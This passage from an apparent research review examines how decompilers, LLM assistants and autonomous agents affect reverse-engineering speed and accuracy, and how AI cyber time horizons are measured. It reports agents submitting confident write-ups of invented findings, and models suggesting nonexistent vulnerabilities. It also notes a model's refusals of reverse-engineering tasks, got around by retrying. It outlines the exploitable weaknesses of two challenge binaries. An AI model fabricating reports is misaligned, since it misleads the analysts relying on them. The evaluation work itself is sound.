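Participants in the ShieldedCode user study may also have failed because some protected functions were broken and no longer contained the original algorithm. The description of the study does not mention any check that the functions still worked. In a separate test of the language model, only 27% of its first attempts worked correctly at the lightest level of protection, and 15% at the heaviest.

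## Analysts working with a language model

The professionals in the ASPIRE study wrote tools to reduce the amount of protected code they had to read by hand. Other researchers have measured how much a tool helps by giving analysts similar tasks with and without it. These researchers vary the assistance, whereas those running obfuscation studies vary the program.

### A more readable decompiler

In *Helping Johnny To Analyze Malware* (2016), Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues compared Hex-Rays, the commercial decompiler for IDA Pro, with two decompilers of their own, DREAM and DREAM++. DREAM never prints `goto` jumps, and DREAM++ also simplifies expressions and names some variables based on how they are used. For example, where Hex-Rays printed a loop that counts characters to the end of a string, DREAM++ printed a call to `strlen`, the standard function for that job.

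In *A Human-Centric Approach For Binary Code Decompilation* (Yakdan, 2018), 21 students who had completed a malware course and nine professional analysts answered questions about six functions from real malware, two with each of three decompilers. Yakdan counted a task as solved if the answers earned more than 70% of the points.

| Decompiler | Tasks solved by students | Tasks solved by professionals |
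|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 11 of 42 (26%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| DREAM | 16 of 42 (38%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| DREAM++ | 30 of 42 (71%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

With DREAM++, whose output is more readable than that of Hex-Rays, the odds of success rose by a factor of seven for students and five for professionals. The difference was significant for the students (p < 0.001) but not for the professionals (p = 0.076), and nine professionals were too few to confirm the effect.

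The researchers were testing their own decompiler, and they could tell from the answers which decompiler a participant had used. So few students solved tasks with Hex-Rays that Yakdan could not compare times statistically. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of a higher success rate, but not of a speed-up.

### Two binaries, one with a model

Basque and colleagues studied language models as assistants. They first surveyed 153 reverse engineers, about two-thirds of whom found such models useful only some of the time. Based on the answers, they added six commands to IDA Pro that asked a model to summarize a function, recognize a known algorithm, suggest a function name, suggest variable names, look for vulnerabilities, or explain a library function. Each command sent the model the decompiled code of one function. Analysts could ask other questions in a chat window.

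The 48 participants were 24 self-described experts, who averaged six years of experience, and 24 self-described novices, who averaged two. Everyone analyzed two binaries and could use a language model on one of them, chosen at random. They could not run the programs or use a debugger, and they decided when to stop. The researchers recorded 109 hours of work, or about 69 minutes per binary, and 1,517 requests to a model.

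Both binaries are unobfuscated, with 26 functions and 400 to 500 lines of source code. Each protects a secret text called the flag, and participants had to explain how to obtain it.

RPC is a server with its own communication protocol, which combines Base64 (which writes any data as ordinary characters), run-length encoding (which replaces repeated values with a count) and TEA (a published encryption algorithm). A logged-in client can send bytes that trigger operations on a small area of memory. One operation loads a file, such as the flag, but only for the administrator. An attacker has to find the administrator's name in the code and notice that the key to the password comes from a random number generator started with the current time. An attacker who knows that time to within an hour has only 3,600 keys to try.

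Secrets stores encrypted files for several users. It turns each user's password into a key and saves a hash (a short fingerprint) of the key in a file named `.shadow`. The `show` command, which displays files, does not confine users to their own folder, so `show ../admin/.shadow` reveals the administrator's hash. The keys depend on only two bytes, so there are 65,536 possible keys. An attacker can hash each one until the result matches the administrator's hash, then decrypt the flag with that key.

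The table lists the seven discoveries that counted toward the understanding score for each program.

| RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|
| Number of the operation that reads the flag | The program manages files |
| Administrator's name and password | It can encrypt them |
| Random numbers depend on the time | `.shadow` holds a hash of the key |
| The data is encrypted | The method of making keys is weak |
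| Base64 | `show` can read other users' files |
| Run-length encoding | AES, the encryption algorithm |
| TEA | DJB2, the hash algorithm |

A write-up could earn four points on RPC by naming the three algorithms and mentioning encryption, without explaining how to log in or reach the flag. Language models are also good at recognizing published algorithms, so this scoring probably favors analysts who have one.

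The comparison also depends on the binaries being equally difficult, because no participant analyzed the same one twice. The researchers matched the binaries on complexity metrics, but the experiments on obfuscated code suggest that such metrics are a poor guide to analysis time. In the published table of survey answers, 31 of the 48 participants agreed that the difficulty was similar and 12 disagreed, but the paper's text gives 43 as the number who agreed.

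### Novices nearly doubled their rate

Novices earned 0.07 points per minute with a model and 0.04 without one (p = 0.03). Basque and colleagues report this as a 98.55% increase, presumably calculated from unrounded rates. They found no significant difference between novices with a model and experts, whether or not the experts had one. The experts' rate rose slightly with a model, but not significantly.

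Elsewhere in the paper, the rate for novices without a model is 0.06, which would make the increase only about 17%. The 0.06 is probably a mistake. The understanding scores reported with it match the averages for all write-ups, with and without a model, and 0.06 is roughly midway between 0.04 and 0.07.

The published table of scores and times combines sessions with and without a model, so it does not show whether novices using a model earned more points or finished sooner. The doubled rate therefore does not establish that they worked twice as fast.

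The scoring may have contributed to the gain. Write-ups averaged 4.6 points on RPC and 3.3 on Secrets, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two in sessions without a model (p = 0.68), so most of the gap probably comes from sessions with a model. This would be consistent with the model mainly helping people name algorithms, since naming one earns three points on RPC and two on Secrets.

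Novices' rates with a model also varied widely around their average. When the researchers ranked all participants by this rate, five novices were in the top ten and nine in the bottom ten. The top ten averaged 0.17 points per minute and the bottom ten 0.02. If the five fast novices were close to the top-ten average, the other 19 averaged between 0.04 and 0.05, hardly more than the average without a model, which also includes some fast people. The model may have helped a few novices a great deal and most of them only a little.

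Basque and colleagues conclude that models narrow the gap between novices and experts. Establishing this requires testing whether novices gained more than experts, and they report no such test. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other is weaker evidence, as the professionals' results in the decompiler study illustrate.

### Experts and known algorithms

The model had a clearer effect on where experts spent their time. The time they spent on six functions differed significantly between sessions with and without a model. Four of these implemented known algorithms (TEA, Base64 decoding, run-length compression and a standard sorting method), and experts with a model were up to 2.4 times faster on them.

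The paper's introduction describes this gain as a 238% decrease in time, which is impossible because a 100% decrease would leave no time. The detailed results present a similar figure as the smallest gain rather than the largest, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

This kind of gain is plausible. A model trained on many copies of a published algorithm can often identify it from the decompiled code, which gives the analyst a specific guess to check.

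The other two functions contained custom logic, and experts with a model took at least three times as long on them. They also returned much more often to the one that handled requests. EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, explains in a published summary that experts used the time they saved on known algorithms to study the custom code. The measurements fit that explanation, but they would also fit experts spending time checking vague or wrong summaries of the custom code from the model. In either case, recognizing a few functions sooner shortens the whole analysis only in proportion to the time those functions take up.

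The same summary compares the experts with experienced open-source programmers in a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Those programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools. The reverse engineering experts did not slow down overall, so the two results are alike only in showing no gain for experienced people.

### Names from people and from machines

As analysts work, they name variables and functions, correct types and add comments. Without a model, experts made 54 such changes per binary and novices made 41. With a model, experts made 84 and novices 67, including the changes the model made. These are increases of 56% and 63%, both less than the "at least 66%" in the paper's abstract.

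Participants who made more changes themselves had higher understanding scores (p = 0.01), but the number of changes the model made was not significantly related to the score (p = 0.34). Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to decide what a function does, and that a ready-made name lets them skip this step.

The causation could also run the other way, since analysts can name a function once they have understood it. A model will name it whether or not the analyst understands it. To find out, researchers would have to give some analysts ready-made names and have others write their own.

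The model's names were not generally worse than people's. For 13 functions with known algorithms, 85% of the model's names matched the function's purpose, compared with 66% of people's names. Basque and colleagues call this difference significant but print a p-value of 0.4, probably a misprint for 0.04. For the other 37 functions, the model got 57% right and people 65%, but the difference was not significant. Understanding rates were also higher when participants more often asked for a summary and then renamed the function themselves.

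In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), Yang, Grandel and colleagues tested machine-generated names and types on 40 people, mostly students, all with some experience of reverse engineering. The participants answered eight questions about four decompiled functions of at most 50 lines each. For each function, the researchers randomly showed each participant either the plain Hex-Rays output or the same code with names and types predicted by DIRTY, a machine-learning tool.

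The predictions had no significant effect on time or correctness. Participants took an estimated 26 seconds longer per question with them, and the published standard error gives a 95% range from about 7 seconds faster to a minute slower. A large time saving is therefore unlikely on these tasks. The result for correctness is less precise, and the odds of a right answer could have been anywhere from 40% lower to 45% higher.

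One function, `postorder`, visits every item in a tree-shaped data structure and calls another function on each. Participants had to match its three arguments to their purposes. In simplified form, they saw one of these:

```c
// decompiler output
postorder(long *a1, function *a2, long a3) {
    v5 = a2(a3, a1);
}

// with predicted names and types
postorder(tree *t, void *e, compare_function *cmp) {
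    ret = e(cmp, t);
}
```

The code calls `e`, so `e` must be the function, and `cmp` is extra data. The predicted names and types suggest the opposite. Almost everyone who saw the plain output answered correctly, but nearly half of those who saw the predictions answered incorrectly (p = 0.011). Those who avoided the mistake explained that they checked how the code used each argument, while the others relied on the predicted names and types. Across all four functions, participants who answered incorrectly rated the predicted types more helpful than those who answered correctly did (p = 0.025).

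Participants nevertheless preferred the predicted names to the decompiler's. Analysts' opinions of a tool are therefore weak evidence that it makes them faster or more accurate.

Identifier renaming slowed the students who attacked the Java programs, but it would lose this potency if machine-generated names worked as well as the originals. Yang and colleagues found no evidence that they do. Their experiment gave participants the relevant function, however, so it did not test whether such names help people find it.

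Yang and colleagues also conclude that the usual measures of similarity between predicted and original names do not predict how well people understand the code. On several measures, people tended to take longer when the predicted names were closer to the originals. But the study used only four functions, so each measure has four values to compare, and one difficult function with well-predicted names could produce the whole pattern.

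### Vulnerabilities that did not exist

In the study by Basque and colleagues, 20 of the 96 write-ups contained at least one false claim about the program, split evenly between sessions with and without a model. But only people with a model described something that did not exist. Three of them reported a nonexistent buffer overflow in RPC, a flaw that lets input be written beyond the memory reserved for it.

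In each case, the model had suggested the overflow after the participant asked it to look for vulnerabilities. The three suggestions concerned different functions, and the participants spent more than twice the average time on them. A false lead of this kind takes a long time to rule out because an analyst who cannot run the program has to do it by reading the code.

The researchers trace only the three invented overflows to the model's suggestions, which is 6% of the 48 sessions with a model. According to EURECOM's summary, a model's suggestions misled people in about 20% of sessions, but the paper does not support that figure. Half of the 20 write-ups with errors came from people working without a model.

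The more often participants asked for vulnerabilities, the lower their understanding scores tended to be (a correlation of −0.35). Some may have asked because they were already stuck. Participants made only 34 such requests in total, so the evidence that this command is harmful comes mainly from the three clear cases.

### When analysts asked for help

The ten participants with the highest understanding rates made 29 requests on average and the bottom ten made 37, but the difference was not significant. The top ten made half as many requests per function (1.7 compared with 3.4) and half as many about functions longer than 31 lines. Nine of the top ten typically made all their requests about a function the first time they opened it.

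Basque and colleagues conclude that a model helps most when an analyst first sees a function and less when the analyst keeps asking about it. This is reasonable advice, but the comparison does not show that following it would make a slow analyst faster. The researchers chose the two groups by their results, and someone who understands a function quickly has no reason to ask about it again. The groups did not differ significantly in their earlier experience of using models for reverse engineering (p = 0.78).

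### The models of 2024 and 2025

The participants worked in 2024 and 2025 and used GPT-4o by default, with alternatives that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro. The results therefore measure how much models of that generation helped, mostly by answering prepared questions about one function at a time. They are a poor guide to how much current models help an analyst, especially since Doria and colleagues have tested newer agents that analyze the same two binaries by themselves.

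Some analysts cannot use the strongest models because their employers do not let them send malware or confidential code to an outside company. In *REx86*, Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) tested models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card. They gave 43 students in a malware course three hours to work out the purpose of a program written for the experiment. The program planted squirrel pictures and web addresses on a computer to incriminate its owner under a fictional government's ban on all mention of small mammals.

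Two groups of students received comments written by a model and could chat with it. One group had a standard model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the other had REx86, a version of the same model with extra training on assembly code. A third group worked without a model. The published percentages correspond to 8 of 15 students solving the task with REx86 (53%), 5 of 16 with the standard model (31%) and 3 of 9 without a model (33%).

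None of these differences was significant. The published p-value for REx86 against no model, 0.916, comes from testing in the wrong direction, and the correct value is about 0.30. The students with REx86 did report understanding individual lines better than those with the standard model (p = 0.031). With groups this small, the experiment could have missed even a large effect on success. Lea and colleagues had also excluded 17 students who had done badly in earlier assignments. If weaker analysts gain most from a model, as the results for novices suggest, this removed the people most likely to show a benefit.

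## AI agents on the same two binaries

In the experiments with assistants, a person did the analysis and could accept or ignore the model's advice. In a study published in October 2026, Doria and colleagues had agents do the analysis without a person. They gave the agents RPC and Secrets, the two binaries from the study by Basque and colleagues, and compared the agents' results with the recorded human sessions. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the team had the participants' write-ups and the logs of what each person had opened in IDA Pro.

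### Ninety runs in IDA Pro

The researchers tested nine models. Three were the closed models GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they called the frontier group. The other six were open-weight models, which anyone can download. The smallest of these fit on a single graphics card, while the largest, such as Kimi K3, need data center hardware. Each model analyzed each binary five times, for 90 runs in total.

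Each agent received the task description and 61 commands for operating IDA Pro, but no advice on strategy. The commands let it decompile functions, look up which ones call each other, and rename things. Like the human participants, it could not run the program. The researchers left the frontier models' extended reasoning modes off.

A write-up earned one point for each of the seven discoveries that Basque and colleagues had defined. Doria and colleagues dropped the eighth point, for a fully correct solution. The agents produced too many write-ups to grade by hand, so another model, GPT-5.1, answered seven yes-or-no questions about each one. Three people checked 200 of its answers, and it agreed with their consensus on 94.5%. At that rate, it gets an average of about 0.4 answers wrong per write-up. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but the noise is still noticeable when the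 comparison depends on a single point.

### Within one point of the top ten people

For each binary, Doria and colleagues ranked all 48 human participants by understanding rate and used the top ten as the reference group. They then compared understanding scores without accounting for time.

The researchers used a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the agent is at least one point worse than people and checks whether the data rule this out. They chose a one-point margin because even strong analysts sometimes miss an item. An ordinary significance test, which checks whether two averages differ, can easily miss a real gap with only five runs and ten people, so finding no significant difference would not show that an agent is as good as a person.

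On Secrets, for example, the three frontier models averaged 5.07 points and the top ten people 5.50, a difference of −0.43. Allowing for variation between runs and between people, the researchers calculated with 95% confidence that the true difference was no worse than −0.92. That is less than a full point behind, so the models passed as a group (p = 0.029). On RPC, the averages were 5.20 and 6.70, and the true difference could have been as bad as −2.21, so the group failed.

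The group passed on Secrets even though Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 3.2, more than two points behind the top people, because the other two models made up for it. The individual models' scores are more informative than the group result.

| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
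| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 each passed on both binaries, even after a correction for running 18 tests. The other six models scored at least two points below the top people on both binaries.

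This is good evidence that the three successful models found about as much as the strongest participants did. It is weaker evidence that they could have carried out the attacks, because so many of the points come from naming algorithms. GPT-5.5 Pro earned six points in every run on Secrets, and Doria and colleagues do not say which discovery it missed. Without the eighth point, the scores don't show which write-ups would have led to the flag.

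The test also accounts for variation between runs and between people, but not between programs. Both binaries are small and mix published algorithms with a planted weakness. A model could match the top people on these two and do much worse than them on another program.

### Reading each function once

The successful agents moved through the binaries very differently from people. Doria and colleagues mapped which functions call which and followed each analyst's path across the map. An invented program with six functions shows how they counted:

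```
main
├── handle_request
│   ├── decode
│   └── decrypt
└── log_in
    └── make_key
```

To see all six functions, a person might open `main`, `handle_request`, `decode`, `handle_request` again, `decrypt`, `handle_request`, `main`, `log_in` and `make_key`. Each move goes to a function that the current one calls or is called by, and three of the nine views are repeats. An agent might see the same six by requesting `main`, `make_key`, `handle_request`, `log_in`, `decode` and `decrypt`. Three of its five moves are jumps, which are moves between functions on different levels with no direct call between them, and it opens no function twice.

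The table compares the three successful models with the top ten people, using the median session.

| | RPC, agents | RPC, people | Secrets, agents | Secrets, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that were jumps | 82% | 7% | 74% | 31% |
| Views that were repeats | 8% | 86% | 6% | 77% |
| Functions opened | 96% | 93% | 88% | 94% |

The differences in jumps and repeats were significant on both binaries, while the differences in the share of functions opened were not. Doria and colleagues call the agents' strategy "greedy fetching". The successful agents never renamed or commented on anything, although they had commands to do so.

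People and agents probably differ more in how often they have to reopen code than in how often they consult it. Decompiled code that an agent has requested stays in its context, the text available to the model at every step, so the agent can consult a function again without the log recording it. A person who has forgotten a detail has to reopen the function, which is also why people use names and comments as notes.

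The experts Mantovani and colleagues recorded also returned to code less often than novices, but they skipped irrelevant code, whereas the agents opened nearly everything. Doing so takes little context in a program with 26 functions, and the strongest models used less than 6% of theirs.

To see how widely this strategy would work, Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and measured the length of the output. A context of a million tokens (short pieces of text) was too small for 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications. Disassembly takes up about twice as much space as decompiled code. In the largest programs, an agent has to choose what to read, and neither RPC nor Secrets tests that skill.

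### With the source code, or the whole program at once

Doria and colleagues also tested how much the information lost in compilation affects the agents' scores. They altered IDA Pro to return a function's original source code, with all names and types, whenever an agent asked to decompile it. Across the nine models, average scores rose by 0.80 points on RPC and 0.58 on Secrets. The scores of the three successful models barely changed, but they were already so close to seven that they had little room to rise.

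The average share of functions these three models opened fell from 89% to 65% on RPC and from 73% to 33% on Secrets. This is probably because they could tell what a function did from a meaningful name, without opening it.

Missing names therefore seem to make agents read more code, much as they made the Java students search longer. But an agent can request another function with little effort, so renaming may delay agents less than it delays people. This is a guess, because Doria and colleagues do not report how long the runs with source code took.

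Many of the weaker models had trouble operating the tools. When the researchers instead put the whole decompiled program into the prompt, Gemma 4 31B's score on RPC rose from 3.2 points to 6.8 with IDA Pro's output and 7.0 with Ghidra's. Both scores passed the test against the top ten people. Gemma 4 31B runs on a single graphics card, so this is encouraging for analysts who cannot send code to an outside company, although no model improved enough with this method to pass on Secrets.

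Full disassembly did not significantly improve overall performance on either binary. An obfuscation that makes decompilers fail might therefore remove most of the weaker models' gains.

### Where 7.2 and 4.2 come from

The three successful models averaged 10.5 minutes on RPC and 11.1 on Secrets, while the top ten people took 75.0 and 46.6 minutes. The ratios of human to agent time are 7.2 for RPC and 4.2 for Secrets. These ratios fit the definition of a speed-up fairly well because people and agents analyzed the same binaries with the same tool and scored similarly. On Secrets, the agents averaged 6.1 points, slightly more than the people they were compared with.

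The agents took about as long on one binary as on the other, so the gap between their speedups of 7.2 and 4.2 comes from the choice of people they were compared with. In the times Basque and colleagues published, all 48 participants averaged 67.6 minutes on RPC and 69.6 on Secrets. The top ten were slower than average on RPC and a third faster on Secrets. The agents were 6.5 times as fast as the average participant on RPC and 6.3 times as fast on Secrets, although the average participant scored two to three points lower.

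Ranking people by points per minute should favor fast analysts and so make the agents' lead look smaller than it would against equally thorough but slower ones. However, the top and bottom ten seem to have been chosen by score alone. The averages and spread of the published scores imply that everyone in the top ten on RPC scored 6 or 7, and everyone in the bottom ten 1 or 2. Ranking by rate would normally mix high and low scores, because a quick, shallow analysis can beat a slow, thorough one.

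The researchers selected the agents as well, since the times of 10.5 and 11.1 minutes cover only the three of nine models that passed. That is fair for a user who already knows which models are good at this work, but it means the comparison is between the best models and the best people.

### Did the top ten have help?

Doria and colleagues describe their human reference as the ten strongest "unassisted" participants. But the groups of 10, 28 and 10 add up to all 48 participants on each binary, and every participant had access to a language model on one of the two binaries, so about half of the human sessions on each binary must have been assisted.

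The description could still be accurate if all of the top ten happened to work alone. If exactly half of the sessions were assisted and assistance made no difference, the chance of this would be about 3 in 10,000 for each binary, so either the group sizes or the word "unassisted" is probably wrong.

If the top ten included assisted people, the ratios of 7.2 and 4.2 compare agents with a mix of unaided people and people using GPT-4o or a similar model. The agents' lead over unaided people could be larger, since removing the assisted sessions would leave fewer strong results to choose from. A reader cannot correct the ratios without knowing which sessions were in the reference group.

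### Minutes that nobody counted

The human times also have problems. Participants worked online when it suited them and received a $50 gift card whether or not their solution was correct. They had little reason to hurry, and the recorded minutes may include breaks. It is also unclear whether the times include the write-up, because Basque and colleagues say in one place that it was saved when the clock stopped and in another that participants completed it afterwards.

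Nobody measured how long a person would need to check the agents' results, which matters because agents submit confident reports even when they have found nothing. Seventeen of the 90 runs scored zero, and in 12 of these the agent made at most two useful requests to IDA Pro before submitting a full write-up of invented findings. All 12 came from open-weight models, and none from Kimi K3. The grading deducted no points for false claims, and Doria and colleagues do not report how many the successful agents made.

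Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes, an invented figure, to check an agent's write-up. The total becomes 40.5 minutes for RPC and 41.1 for Secrets, and the ratios fall to 1.9 and 1.1. If a colleague's write-up needs the same check, the ratios are 2.6 and 1.9. Checking could easily take longer than the agent's own work, though an analyst who can run the program might need only a few minutes to try the proposed attack.

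### Published programs and published answers

Basque and colleagues released the binaries and their source code before some of the tested models finished training. Doria and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may have included the programs, which could have made these models faster and raised their scores. They consider the risk smaller because the scoring criteria and the solutions never became public.

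That reassurance is hard to accept because the February 2026 paper by Basque and colleagues explains how to solve both challenges and lists what earned each point. If a model was trained on text from after that date, its training data could include the answers.

The experiment with source code offers some evidence that the agents were not simply relying on memorized programs. The successful agents read much less when they received the source, which would not be expected if they had already memorized it. However, a model might have memorized the fact that Secrets has weak keys without memorizing any code. Testing agents on new, unpublished binaries would settle the question.

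### Small, unprotected programs and older models

Basque and colleagues deliberately left flattening and similar techniques out of both binaries, so the ratios can't be used to tell whether obfuscation that slows people also slows agents. The agents' lead could grow or shrink on a protected version, depending on whether the protection slows people or agents more.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the ones Doria and colleagues tested, so the results are a lower bound on what agents can do now. A stronger model might finish sooner or read less code, but it could hardly score much higher, because the three successful models already averaged at least six of the seven points. Measuring further progress in understanding would require harder binaries and new measurements of how long people take to analyze them.

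### BINREX and a 96-fold gain

A much larger figure appears in *USENIX Security 2026 我实验室将有 8 篇论文在会上进行分享!* (2026), a Fudan University laboratory's announcement of its eight papers at the security conference. One paper presents BINREX, an agent that analyzes binaries without running them. It breaks a question into smaller tasks, writes IDA Pro scripts to carry them out, and checks the output before assembling a report.

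BINREX solved 83.3% of 72 test tasks, compared with 43.1% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with IDA Pro. Total analysis time fell from 87.9 to 36.1 hours, or from about 73 to 30 minutes per task. These figures appear to compare BINREX with other AI systems, not with people. In industrial use, BINREX identified 395 unknown malware samples with a "96× average efficiency gain over experts".

Fudan University mentions a human study but gives neither the number of participants nor their tasks, and it does not define efficiency. Efficiency could mean samples processed per hour, in which case 96 copies of an agent that each worked as fast as one expert would produce a 96-fold gain without finishing any single analysis sooner. Identifying a file as malware can also take far less understanding than explaining how to extract a secret from it. Without the experts' hours and the accuracy of both the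 experts and BINREX, the figure does not show how much faster BINREX analyzes a binary than a person does.

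## Human completion times in AI cyber evaluations

Doria and colleagues compared agents with people on only two binaries. Researchers who test AI systems' hacking skills have gathered human completion times for hundreds of tasks, but mainly use them to rate each task's difficulty. From these ratings they calculate a model's time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

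### How a time horizon works

METR introduced the method for software engineering. Evaluators find out how long each task takes an expert, run a model on all the tasks, and fit a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The curve comes from a theory that exam designers use, as Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, explains. In this theory, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a student's ability and a question's difficulty. METR's idea was to use human time as the measure of difficulty. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

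P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the expert's time, h is the model's 50% horizon and k determines how steeply success falls. For an invented model with a horizon of 60 minutes and k = 1, the formula gives:

| Expert's time | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 20% |

The same model has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so horizons are comparable only at the same success rate.

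The horizon formula does not include the time the model takes, so a horizon does not measure speed-up. Two models that solve the same tasks have the same horizon, even if one takes three minutes on a task that takes a human one hour (a speed-up of 20) and the other takes three hours (a speed-up of 0.33). When a horizon doubles, the model can solve longer tasks, but it may be no faster.

A model's time horizon also depends on which experts are timed. A junior reverse engineer may take up to three times as long as a senior one, according to *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026). If juniors took three times as long on every task, a model with a three-hour horizon based on senior engineers' times would have a nine-hour horizon based on junior engineers' times, with the same successes and failures.

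### The first team to solve a puzzle

Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks, from commands that take a person half a second to a competition puzzle that took 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, meaning that they were expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take people six minutes. This was a tenth of the horizon METR had found for software engineering. The horizon for cyber tasks had been doubling about every five months.

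Several of the longer tasks involved reverse engineering. In one, contestants had to work out how a service kept track of stored keys, then use a published weakness in its hash function to make the service accept a key that nobody had stored. The first team to succeed took about 7.5 hours.

For one of the five sets, Peters had recorded times of this kind, known as first-blood times. He estimated most of the others with the help of an AI model, relying on it more as the tasks became longer and more complex.

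A first-blood time is the fastest result in a competition, so a typical expert would probably need longer. When a reader raised this objection, Peters agreed it could be a major reason for the short horizon, because he had based his other competition estimates on these times. If typical experts took four times as long as the winners on every task, the six-minute horizon would become 24 minutes.

Other features of competitions make the times harder to correct. Several teammates may work on a puzzle at once, so the total human effort can exceed the time on the clock. A team may also solve other puzzles first, and the clock then includes the time spent on those.

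Average completion times also vary widely with skill. On one challenge in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), beginners took an average of 3.0 hours, intermediate players 1.7 and experts 0.6. The standard deviation among intermediate players was 2.0 hours, more than their average time, so even a baseline for one skill level depends heavily on who takes part.

### Ten professionals and a larger token budget

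In a later post, Peters listed the weaknesses of his study, including using AI-assisted time estimates and giving each model one attempt per task. The work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, as he recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*.

Lyptus published a study in 2026 with 291 tasks and ten professional hackers, who helped calibrate the human times. The most recent models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, respectively (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). Horizons had doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024.

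Much of the difference between the six-minute and three-hour horizons probably comes from the new tasks, the new human times and looser limits on the models. An increase of that size is five doublings, which would take more than two years at Lyptus's rate, but the best models in the two studies came out about ten months apart.

Each model could use two million tokens per task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that when Lyptus allowed GPT-5.3 Codex ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The experts' completion times had not changed, but the model presumably ran for longer on the tasks where it used the extra tokens. A larger budget can therefore raise a model's horizon while lowering its average speed-up.

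Lyptus's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered professionals tasks matched to their skills, such as binary exploitation. Matching tasks to skills is a sensible way to get expert times, but a reverse engineer working in their own specialty will usually be faster than a security professional chosen at random. The three-hour horizon combines reverse engineering with web attacks, cryptography and other work, so it is not specific to reverse engineering.

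### The AI Security Institute's tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has its own set of short, self-contained hacking tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that there are 95 tasks and that the advanced ones include reverse engineering and unpacking obfuscated malware.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks, with expert estimates used for the rest. AISI prefers an 80% horizon and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

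Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI began to run out of difficult tasks. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. To calculate a horizon, evaluators need tasks long enough for the model to fail. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate one.

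The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks because AISI timed only a few experts on these six. One unusually quick or slow expert could noticeably change a strong model's estimated time horizon.

By July 2026 the suite had 96 tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models by success rate on 70 of them, grouped by the experience each task requires. Eight tasks were at the top level, which corresponds to ten or more years in cybersecurity. Years of experience are a doubtful measure of difficulty, though, since the most experienced analysts in the study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues did worst.

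The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI got around this by retrying a few times. Anyone measuring a speed-up would have to count the time lost to refusals.

Alongside these short tasks, AISI runs more complex tests called cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that both models had solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, with their safeguards against misuse switched off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and took five hours.

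Five hours is the model's time, and calculating a speed-up also requires knowing how long people need for the same range. For The Last Ones, an easier range with 32 steps, AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. Ranges test long attacks better than isolated puzzles do, but they combine many skills, so neither success nor total time shows how quickly a model reverse engineers a program.

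### Twelve hours against ten minutes

AISI has published one comparison of human and AI times for reverse engineering. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved a task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds that could take a human expert about 12 hours. The ratio is about 69, far above the 7.2 and 4.2 that Doria and colleagues found for RPC and Secrets.

This can be read as a speed-up, since the human and the model had the same task and needed the same answer. But it comes from a single task, which AISI may have chosen because the result was striking. The human time is also a round number, not an average over a group of known size. The ratio shows that a model can be dozens of times faster than a human on a hard reverse engineering task. It cannot be used as an estimate for reverse engineering in general, because the model may be only slightly faster on other tasks and may fail on some.

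### People with and without AI at RAND

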